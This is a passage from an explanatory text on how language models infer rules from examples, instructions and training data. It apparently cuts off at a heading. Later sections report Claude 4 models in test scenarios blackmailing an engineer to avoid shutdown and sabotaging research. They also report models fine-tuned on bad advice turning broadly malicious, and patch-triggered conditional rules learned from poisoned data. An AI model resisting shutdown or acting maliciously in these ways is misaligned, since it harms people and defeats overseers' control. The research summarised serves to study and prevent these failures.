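Training to specialise is a mixture problem in which each document is a group of observations. As with linearly independent components earlier, groups of three are enough in principle to identify the topics if there are no more topics than words in the vocabulary. Learning the topics takes on the order of DK training words, here about 16,000. The amount of data needed to learn the in-context rule doesn't depend on D, so when there are many topics, the model learns that rule first. As the training data grow, the model shifts to the specialised solution and its predictions for new topics get worse. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this is inevitable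 unless something limits the model or its training. Small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) matched both predictions without any fitted constants.

A specialised model can find the intended rule from a short prompt if the rule is on its memorised list. Otherwise, more examples may only make it more confident in a similar rule that is on the list. A model with a general solution can learn the missing rule but needs more examples. Tong and colleagues point out that a model can also perform an unlisted task by dividing it into steps that are each on the list. Errors in the steps add up, so one unfamiliar step can spoil the result. When they had a model add seven-digit numbers by following a plan with steps it could not do reliably, it did worse than when it answered directly.

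### Do real models select tasks this way?

The best evidence for the Bayesian account comes from small models trained on a known mixture of tasks, because researchers can then calculate the ideal prediction. In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) trained a transformer on linear functions with ten inputs. The first coefficient was 3 in half of the functions and −3 in the other half. The transformer's errors and the coefficients implied by its answers almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian predictor for every number of examples. Panwar and colleagues argue that the weighted average recognises and solves the task at once, so the model doesn't need separate steps. They also found departures from the Bayesian predictor when models generalised to types of function absent from training.

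Memorising is the best strategy for the tasks seen in training, so such departures from it have led some researchers to call in-context learning non-Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the general solution is also Bayesian, but with a prior over all the tasks that could have occurred. A claim that a model is Bayesian therefore means little without a specified prior.

For a full-sized language model nobody knows the mixture, so the tests are less direct. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted a particular personality. A simple Bayesian model with two candidates, the personality and its absence, predicted held-out behaviour with a correlation of 0.98. To fit this well, however, it had to let evidence grow more slowly than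 the number of examples. The calculation that gave 197 assumed equal evidence from each example. If evidence grew with the square root of the number instead, starting from 0.05 nats for the first example, the same odds would take about 39,000 examples. (The square root is only an illustration, since Bigelow and colleagues fitted the exponent to their data.)

Another test doesn't require knowing the prior. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that the next message will be forwarded. We let the model generate that response, add it to the prompt, and ask about another message of the same kind. The model has received no outside information, so a Bayesian's average prediction should still be 70%. The prediction could rise to 76% after "forward" and fall to 56% after "leave", because 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 56% = 70%. If it fell only to 66% after "leave", the average would be 73%. *Is In-Context Reinforcement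 Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) derives this *martingale property* for models that choose actions, and notes that testing it requires a model that can generate continuations from its own predictions.

According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck, Wang and Holmes found that language models violated the property on several artificial tasks and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general (*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, 2024). The 2026 paper proposes a way to stabilise a model's predictions so that they become coherent in this sense.

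Sensitivity to the order of examples is weaker evidence against the account. In Xie and colleagues' artificial data, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Order would not affect a Bayesian learner that treated the examples as independent, but it would affect one that had learned from continuous documents, because reordering the examples changes the transitions between them.

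Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested several open models on coin tosses, where the correct updates are known. All the models favoured heads before they saw any tosses. Those without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. When the prompt included tosses, the models updated their predictions broadly as Bayes' theorem requires, and Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the models' initial bias towards heads. But when the coin changed halfway through a sequence, their predictions fitted a rule that gives older tosses less weight.

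Discounting of this kind is useful if the coin may change, but it would make close neighbours much harder to separate. Suppose a model multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by 0.95 with each new example. Examples that provide 0.05 nats each would then total at most 1 nat on average, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, however many the user supplies. Two calm safety reports at 1.76 nats each would still move even odds past 19 to 1.

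## Do language models recover the intended rule from examples?

A model may answer wrongly because the examples were ambiguous or because it failed to use them. To tell these apart, some experimenters use examples that fit only one rule. Others use *underspecified* examples, which fit several rules that give different answers in cases that matter. The model's answers in those cases show which rule it follows by default.

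### When only one rule fits

Almost all of the sets of 100 or 200 examples from Liu and colleagues' artificial world fit only one rule. A rule uses at most four of the seven or eight attributes and sets a condition for each, such as being low or medium. Depending on the type of rule, a positive input has to meet every condition, at least one, or at least some number m. There were 16 rules of each type.

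Four open models from 2024 and early 2025 predicted the responses to new inputs from a set of examples and, in a separate request, stated the rule behind the same examples. Liu and colleagues then worked out what the stated rule would have predicted. Half of the new inputs were positive, so guessing scores 0.50. The table gives the range across the four models.

| | Every condition | At least one condition | At least m conditions |
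|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct predictions | 0.72–0.83 | 0.69–0.80 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Accuracy of the stated rule | 0.52–0.63 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Share of stated rules that were fully correct | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, if the prompt names the relevant attributes | 0.19–0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, if the prompt also gives the allowed levels | 0.97–1.00 | above 0.80 | 0.00–1.00 |

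The direct predictions were much better than the stated rules, but they fell well short of what was possible, because the examples determined the correct response to at least 99.9% of the new inputs.

The models never picked out exactly the right attributes because they named nearly all of them, between 6.6 and 7.5 on average. Extra attributes can make a rule much less accurate. Suppose two conditions matter and a model adds five more, each of which allows two of its attribute's three levels. If an input has to meet every condition, the stated rule accepts only (2/3)⁵, or 13%, of the inputs it should accept, and its accuracy is about 57%. If meeting one condition is enough, the stated rule accepts almost everything, and its accuracy is 50%. Both accuracies are close to those in the table.

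The models also tended to allow too many levels for the attributes that did matter. Results were similar on MONK-1, an established test problem in which three attributes matter. Direct predictions were right 65% to 81% of the time, and the stated rules were right 48% to 52% of the time.

### Supplying parts of the rule

Naming the relevant attributes in the prompt helped only when an input had to meet every condition. When the prompt also gave the allowed levels, most of the rules the models stated were correct. But for two of the three rule types, the attributes and levels are the whole rule, so the models only had to copy them. For the third type, they still had to work out m, the number of conditions an input had to meet, and the share of rules they got right ranged from none for Gemma to all for Mistral. Even the correct answers may not show much inference from examples, because m was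 always a bare majority of the conditions and a model could have guessed it.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether models check such hints against the examples. They added one false level to each condition in the hint and left the examples unchanged, so the examples contradicted the hint. Recovery fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule type, and in the twelfth it was already zero. For rules where meeting one condition was enough, Mistral's recovery fell from 1.00 to 0.16. The models seem to have relied on the hint much more than on the examples.

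Training helped, whereas asking the models to reason step by step, or to criticise and revise their rules, did not reliably help. Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 rules of the "at least m" type, both to state the rule and to predict responses. On new rules, its recovery rose from 0.00 to 0.97 and its prediction accuracy from 0.64 to 0.98. It did about as well on the two types of rule not seen in training. When they trained it only to state rules, recovery rose to 0.96 but prediction accuracy fell to chance.

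So the examples contained enough information, and a small model could learn to extract it. But training may also have taught the model which rules were possible. The original prompt explained how conditions combine but did not state every restriction on the allowed levels, so an untrained model may have been choosing from a larger hypothesis class than the one Liu and colleagues checked.

### The stated rule and the rule in use

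A model that states the wrong rule may still be using something better to make its predictions. For each of the four models, the stated rule would have reversed about a third of the correct direct predictions (32% to 39%), so those predictions can't have come from it. But the models also made too many errors to have been using the true rule.

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) propose that models rely on similar examples instead of a general rule. One of their rules turns a list [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. A model that has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] could adapt that answer without knowing the rule. Adapting an answer this way works only for inputs close to the examples.

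Given five examples of such a rule, Claude 3.5 gave the right output for 79% of new lists but stated the right rule only 44% of the time. GPT-4o scored 68% and 41%. To check whether outputs were easier to guess, Li and colleagues gave the models three examples and altered one so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66% to 15% for outputs and from 50% to 13% for rules, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the gap. Ambiguity might explain part of it, since Li and colleagues did not check that the five examples fit only one rule.

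A model's stated rules can also agree closely with its behaviour. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* found in 2025 that the rules a model stated were highly consistent with how it classified new cases, and argued that both probably came from the same internal representation. How far we can trust a stated rule as evidence may therefore depend on the task and on how the experimenter asks for the rule.

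### Newer models

The models that Liu and colleagues tested are well behind the strongest models of 2026. More recent evidence comes from puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and must make the same change to a new grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 such puzzles and checked by hand that three examples made each rule clear. They then tested eight open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on ten new grids per puzzle.

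The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and poorly on those about counting (33%). Every model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with 63% accuracy would get all ten right in 63% of puzzles if, in each puzzle, it either applied the correct rule perfectly or got every grid wrong. It would do so in only 1% if it had the same independent chance of an error on every grid. The result lies between the two, so models must often have used a partly right rule or applied the correct rule unreliably.

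*Witness* (2026) separates finding a rule from applying it, using games whose rules the player has to discover. When the prompt explained the rules, Anthropic's Opus 5 solved every level and scored 97.8. That was 34.1 points higher than with general advice of the same length, so its main difficulty had been finding the rules. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B gained one point, to 10.1, so it could seldom play well even with the rules.

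### Which rule does a model prefer?

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and models sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", with a label of X or Y. The label might depend on whether the sentence mentioned an animal or on whether the location was outdoors. In one experiment, the researchers gave two labelled examples, one with an animal outdoors and one with a person indoors, followed by a sentence that the two rules would label differently.

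When the instructions did not name the feature that mattered, people and the better models were right about half the time. People, however, always chose the negation when the label could depend on either a negation or a proper noun, so they scored 100% when negation was the intended rule. When the instructions named the feature, people were nearly perfect and the largest GPT-3 models trained with human feedback came close, but most other models did poorly.

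Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, looked more systematically for the features that models use by default. A typical prompt contained eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the label could depend on either sentiment or subject. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then showed which feature it was using.

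When examples fit several rules, the rule a language model follows depends on both the task and the model's training. Two versions of GPT-3 labelled reviews by sentiment much more often than by subject, length or punctuation. On tasks with pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether one follows from the other, the original GPT-3 tended to use superficial features, such as whether the sentences shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to perform the usual task. Neither version showed a clear tendency when the examples concerned toxic comments.

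Later models have defaults too. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve 480 ARC-style puzzles and state the rule. The intended rule for one puzzle was to choose the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead found the rarest colours, sorted them by their numbers in the prompt, and chose the second. Its rule fitted every example and gave the right answer.

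About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The comparison is not quite even, because people saw pictures and the models saw numbers. Writing colours as numbers allows additional rules, since 3 is less than 5 but green is not less than grey. Three examples can therefore make a rule clear to a human reviewer but leave other rules open to a model.

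In this experiment, the stated rules were reasonable evidence of what the models did. They matched the answers in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, perhaps partly because each model gave its rule and answer together. When the models saw pictures, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, the reverse of the usual pattern. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%, so it could recover a rule that it was unable to apply.

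### Can a model test its own default?

In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), models can gather more evidence. A game might begin with three vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animals". The model proposes three more items, is told whether they fit the rule, and can continue for up to 20 turns.

Models usually guessed the narrower category first. By the size principle, that would be sensible if the items were a random sample of animals, but the experimenters had deliberately chosen them from the narrower category. Proposing more vertebrates could not expose the mistake because they fit both rules, so the model had to try an invertebrate, such as a beetle.

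GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of games. Only 27% of its tests were ones it expected to confirm its current guess. Among models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were of this kind, and the best of these models found the rule in 41% of games. Across all 12 models, those that ran more of these tests tended to find the rule less often (rank correlation −0.78). Stronger models might also do better for other reasons, but in these games a model could usually correct its guess only by testing something outside it.

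Prior knowledge can mislead frontier models in the same way. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five of them inferred scientific laws, some real and some altered. Familiarity with the real law hurt performance on the altered version. Choosing their own experiments helped the strongest models but hurt weaker ones when they could run only a few experiments.

### What does it take to override a default?

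Si and colleagues tried four ways of steering GPT-3 towards an intended rule it was otherwise less likely to follow: using meaningful label words instead of 0 and 1, adding an instruction, adding an explanation to each example, and replacing eight of the sixteen examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule. The table shows how often the instruction-trained version followed the intended rule when the usual task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

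| | Government text or fiction | Which sentence is longer | Whether the sentences share words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 29% | 27% | 39% |
| Meaningful label words | 96% | 23% | 36% |
| Instruction | 71% | 34% | 35% |
| Explanations | 76% | 54% | 42% |
| Eight deciding examples | 66% | 40% | 52% |

A learner that trusted the examples and considered only the two rules would need one example that distinguished them. Eight such examples were not enough to make GPT-3 follow any of these rules reliably. Labels such as "government" and "fiction" worked much better than examples when the intended rule was based on the type of text, but comparable labels did not help when it was based on length or shared words. The model may have had trouble detecting some features, though the original GPT-3 followed the shared-words rule 70% of the time without any help.

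Across all tasks, instructions raised the rate at which the instruction-trained version followed the less usual rule from 31% to 55%, and explanations raised it to 64%. For the original GPT-3, instructions lowered the rate slightly, from 47% to 45%, while examples that distinguish between the rules raised it to 66%. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) finds that language models pick up a length-based preference from examples, so some models can learn even the rules that GPT-3 resisted.

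Sometimes a few deciding examples are enough. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) gave the small model Gemma-2 2B ten examples of turning verbs into the past tense. Seven also fitted "copy the word", as "cut" does, and the other three fitted only the past-tense rule. The model was right 95% of the time. Altering its internal representations of the ambiguous examples made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when the paper replaced those of the deciding examples with ones from a prompt with no ambiguous examples. The model apparently processes a deciding example differently when ambiguous ones are present, which helps it override them.

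Tamkin and colleagues asked a GPT-3 model to write commands that create online storage for a company's users. The prompt's two examples both had Japanese names and put the storage in Japan, which left open whether the location should depend on the name. For new users, the model chose another region far more often if the name was white American than if it was Indian or Greek. Adding one example with a name from one of these groups, also stored in Japan, was enough for the model to choose Japan for other names from that group almost every time.

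The number of deciding examples needed to override a default therefore varies. One was enough for the storage commands and three for the past tense, but eight were too few for some of GPT-3's preferences. As the earlier formula for posterior odds implies, the number depends on how strongly the model favours the other rule and how much evidence it takes from each example. Adding more ambiguous examples is a poor substitute for adding deciding ones. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of examples that identified the rule generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

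Models can need more examples than necessary to learn the intended rule, even when many of those examples rule out the alternative. In another experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave people and models up to 20 random sentences whose label depended on one of two features. After the first sentence, each new one has a 50% chance of distinguishing the two rules, so five sentences are enough to identify the correct rule 94% of the time. The best GPT-3 model outperformed the human participants, but every model did considerably worse than an ideal learner. After all 20 sentences, the best models still had trouble naming the feature in four of the six tasks.

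Training can make a model better at using this evidence. Tamkin and colleagues trained the original GPT-3 on just 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks. It then did at least as well on the other two tasks as the model trained with human feedback. Training on similar but unambiguous prompts did not improve its performance.

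## What do models learn when training data fits several behaviours?

Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds, whereas examples in a prompt leave them unchanged. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data but give different responses on other inputs. This is *underspecification* in training. The training procedure determines which of these settings the model ends up with, since the data alone does not.

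The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes this problem in its research agenda. According to AISI's *Learning Theory*, training data fixes behaviour only on the narrow range of inputs it contains, and infinitely many functions match the data on those inputs but differ on others. Which function a model learns depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies to learn some functions rather than others that come from the network's design, the training algorithm, the order of the training data and other choices. AISI adds that most explanations of failures in unfamiliar situations are made after the fact and could not have been used to predict the failures.

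### How training picks a rule

The defective folder from the inbox example, in which every safety report is angry and every other message is calm, shows how a preference can arise. Suppose the assistant gives each message a score,

score = w₁ × anger + w₂ × safety,

and forwards it if the score is above 0.5. A safety problem may take up one phrase, while anger colours the whole message, so let anger count as 3 when present and safety as 1. Training aims for a score of 1 on forwarded messages and 0 on the rest. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the folder perfectly.

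*Gradient descent*, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Each step adds a multiple of (3, 1) to the weights, because that is the only nonzero input. If both weights start at zero, w₁ stays three times as large as w₂, and training ends at 0.3 and 0.1. An angry parcel complaint then scores 0.9 and a calm safety report scores 0.1. The assistant has learned the anger rule, although the safety rule fits the folder equally well.

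Which of the fitting rules the model learns depends on its starting weights. If earlier training had left the weights at 0 and 1, they would already fit the examples in the folder, and gradient descent would leave the safety rule in place. Adding a calm safety report and an angry parcel complaint, each with the right response, would instead remove the ambiguity from the data, since only the weights 0 and 1 fit both.

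### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) brought the problem to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which illustrates it with a simple model of an epidemic. If each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, early cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/D. Early case numbers are enough to estimate this difference but almost useless for estimating β and D separately. Two diseases can therefore produce the same case numbers in the first weeks and very different numbers later.

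| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per infected person per day (β) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Days infectious (D) | 10 | 2.5 |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of people infected at the peak | 30% | 6% |
| Share of people ever infected | 94% | 58% |

A forecaster who fits this model to early cases will predict one of these outcomes or something in between, depending largely on the initial guess for D.

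D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The classifiers had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on stress tests, such as pixelated versions of the images. The usual practice of choosing the model that scores best on held-out data can't help here, because held-out data from the same source has the same gaps as the training data.

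McCoy, Min and Linzen had found an even wider spread in 2019, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained the language model BERT 100 times to predict whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), starting from the same pretrained model and varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. They were also tested on pairs that swap subject and object. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply that the pilot thanked the nurse, so a model that predicts entailment whenever the words match will get every such pair wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

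The wide range of results suggests that BERT has only a weak bias towards either the word-matching rule or the grammatical one, which chance differences between runs could override. With a strong bias, most runs would have learned the same rule. The range also suggests that the training data contained too few sentences for which the two rules give different answers.

In other cases the preference is consistent. The video-game agents described earlier headed for the end of the level instead of the coin. Langosco and colleagues, who ran that experiment, found that putting the coin in a random place in about 2% of the training levels was enough to make the agents miss it much less often. This fits the account of too few deciding examples, though a learner that eliminated every contradicted rule would have needed only one such level. The lack of deciding examples doesn't explain why the agents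 went for the end of the level rather than the coin. That came from the agents' own preferences, perhaps because "keep going right" is easier to learn than recognising a coin.

### Bad advice about cars

Language models can learn a broader behaviour than the one demonstrated. In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

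Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while correct answers on the same subjects produced none. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

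Two rules fit the bad car advice equally well: "give bad advice about cars and otherwise behave as before" and "be harmful". Every question is about cars, so more of the same data would not help to separate them. The models moved towards the broad rule, even though the narrow one seems to have the advantage of leaving their other behaviour unchanged.

A return to the harmful behaviour that safety training had suppressed can't fully explain why fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was as broadly misaligned as the fine-tuned ordinary version.

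The effect also occurs when models are not trained to copy bad answers, whose text might carry other traces of malice. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so the models received only a score for each answer. Rewarding wrong answers also led to broad misalignment. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues argue that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

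They looked for that representation with a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a network's internal activity into many features. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then tested which ones could cause the behaviour. Ten stood out, and the strongest corresponded to a toxic character. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better.

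Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text that activates them. They found many stories about villains and domination. In the pretraining mixture described earlier, a villain is a common component, while an adviser who is malicious only about cars is a rare one. If both predict the bad answers equally well, the villain remains more probable than the adviser however many examples are added.

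The change may also involve what a model loses. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour.

### Is the broad rule really easier?

The persona account explains why a broad rule is available to the model, but comparing it directly with a narrow rule requires finding a narrow one and measuring how hard it is to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Soligo and colleagues that did this and found the broad rule much easier to learn, on measures of efficiency and stability.

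Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrow solution by changing how the learning rate (the size of each training step) varied over time. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several such schedules, but found no run that fitted the advice at least as well as another while doing clearly less harm elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more broadly misaligned it became. This is weaker evidence than Soligo's because schedules are only one way to search, and Zhang and colleagues accept that all their runs may have ended in the same region.

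They also found that some questions drew far more harmful answers than others after fine-tuning. Using the network's internal response to each question before any fine-tuning, they could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. So a model's behaviour after narrow training depends partly on what it was like before, as we would expect if it prefers some of the rules that fit the data over others.

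They also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The least popular answers made the models broadly misaligned, but so did the most popular ones, though less severely. The effect of the popular answers is harder to explain, because they shouldn't have suggested a villain. Some of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may therefore be ordinary damage from fine-tuning.

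*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for such broad generalisation is contested, and tries to separate misalignment from lost capability by pairing each harmful dataset with a benign one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the effect brittle. Wang and colleagues had reversed the misalignment from insecure code with about 200 benign examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, recovery at first seemed almost as quick, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equal, training could move the models back and forth repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. The data with unequal lengths were underspecified, so it was unclear whether the models were responding to good conduct or to length.

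### What contrasting examples do

If every bad answer is about cars, adding good answers about other topics as a remedy may teach a model to be harmful only about cars. The added answers are deciding examples because they contradict "be harmful", but they are consistent with "be harmful about cars".

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how contrasting data can create such a conditional rule. The simplest experiment used a small network that already recognised handwritten digits. The researchers trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each mislabelled as 7 and marked with a white patch in one corner. They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The researchers then tested whether adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 would make the network classify it as a 7.

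| Extra training data | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s called 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 more of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, without the patch | 6.2% |
| 9,000 of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch | 60.5% |

All the extra images had correct labels, but only those in the last row are deciding examples. The original images fit both "call these digits 7" and "call anything with a patch 7", and a plain 3 labelled as a 3 contradicts only the first rule. Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression model that works much like the inbox calculation. The shape of a digit is a large feature and the patch is a small one, so with only patched images the network learns to predict 7 mostly from the shape. Once the same shapes also appear without the patch and with their correct labels, the network has to predict 7 from the patch.

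Even then, more than one rule fits every training image. One labels a patched digit 7 only if the digit is between 0 and 4, while the broader patch rule labels any patched digit 7. The two rules give different answers for the patched 5s and 9s in the test. The network's answers followed the broader rule about 60% of the time, so its tendency to favour some rules over others still matters after training examples have ruled out one candidate.

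Language models behaved similarly. In one case, a model learned to answer a user with a particular name in a nineteenth-century manner, but only when its training also included ordinary answers to users with other names. Contrasting data worked best when it closely resembled the original examples except in the distinguishing feature. In most experiments, unrelated data alone did little or nothing. The regression model can't explain why models sometimes learned the rule from the original examples alone when there were enough of them.

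Checking one part of a training set in isolation is therefore risky. The 500 patched images look nearly harmless by themselves, and the 9,000 plain ones contain no errors. Clarke and colleagues also describe earlier work in which benign data stopped misaligned behaviour on ordinary prompts, but prompts resembling the harmful training data still brought it out, so a test without such prompts would miss the problem.

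### Training for good conduct

A developer who wants a model to behave well everywhere has the opposite problem, because the model can fit the training examples by learning a narrow rule. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing the engineer who was about to shut them down.

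They first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not take the bad option. They then tried responses in which the assistant made the same decision but reasoned openly about ethics. Finally, they tried a different kind of data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

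| Training data | Approximate amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, bad option avoided | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the response | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits of other situations. The model trained on advice did best in the audits, although its training data looked least like the tests.

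The first set of dilemmas fits both "avoid the bad option in stories like this one" and "act ethically", so low scores on the test are poor evidence that the model learned to act ethically. The audits distinguish between the two rules, and their results suggest that the model learned something close to the narrower one.

The improvement from 15% to 3% is harder to explain. Both datasets show the same decisions, but stated reasons make each demonstration more informative. A response that refuses blackmail because it would betray trust fits fewer rules than a bare refusal. How closely a response followed Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why, also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to follow the constitution more closely, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. However, the mismatch between stated rules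 and predictions in the previous section shows that a model can learn to produce good reasons without acting on them, so testing behaviour is still necessary.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude falls back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation. At the time, that training consisted almost entirely of conversations, but the tests had the model act through software tools. Claude might then treat the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and act as an AI in fiction would. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

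They tested the idea by changing those expectations, training models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Few if any of the stories resembled the tests, yet with a large enough set the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Because the documents and stories contained no demonstrations of the tested behaviour, the drop in blackmail suggests that training changed the model's preferences rather than supplying examples that distinguish the intended behaviour from the alternatives.

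Wider coverage also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations, even though the model never needed the tools. The model's behaviour on the tests then improved faster during training. A rule of behaving well only in conversations without tools would have applied to fewer of the training conversations.

The clearest evidence for preferences comes from holding the examples fixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning for good behaviour. The models ended up with different values, which the fine-tuning examples can't explain because they were the same for both. Starting the inbox calculation from different weights has the same effect.

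These methods have not solved the problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Yet training a model on bad advice about cars can affect its answers on every subject. Neither a general preference for broad rules nor one for narrow rules can explain both findings.

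The character a model already has might explain why training on bad advice changes it more than training on good conduct. Consistently bad advice is so unlike a helpful assistant that a different character explains it better, whereas examples of good conduct mostly fit the model's existing character, so training on them changes it little. That would be consistent with the small effect of those first 10,000 responses, since Claude Sonnet 4 had already avoided the bad option in 78% of the tests.

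## What do models do when instructions leave the task open?

People mostly give language models instructions rather than demonstrations, but an instruction is also evidence about the intended behaviour. Suppose a manager tells the inbox assistant to "forward the urgent complaints". A manager who wants safety reports forwarded might choose those words 20% of the time, one who wants angry messages forwarded 10% of the time, and one who wants delivery queries forwarded almost never. The instruction nearly rules out delivery queries, but it favours the safety rule over the anger rule by only 2 to 1. Repeating it wouldn't help, since the manager could repeat it with either rule in mind. The assistant has to guess, look for more evidence or ask.

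### Ambiguous words and missing information

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification. A request is *ambiguous* if the words themselves allow several meanings. It is *underspecified* if the words, together with everything else the model has been given, don't determine which actions the user wants.

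"Delete the old folder" is ambiguous, because "old" could mean created long ago or no longer used. If only one folder on the computer is old in either sense, the context makes clear which one to delete. "Send Priya the report" is clear English, but it is underspecified if there are two reports. In an example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent (a model that acts through software tools) to "handle" some payment requests, and the agent pays them. The user might have wanted it to reject them or just list them.

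### Unclear goals and unclear limits

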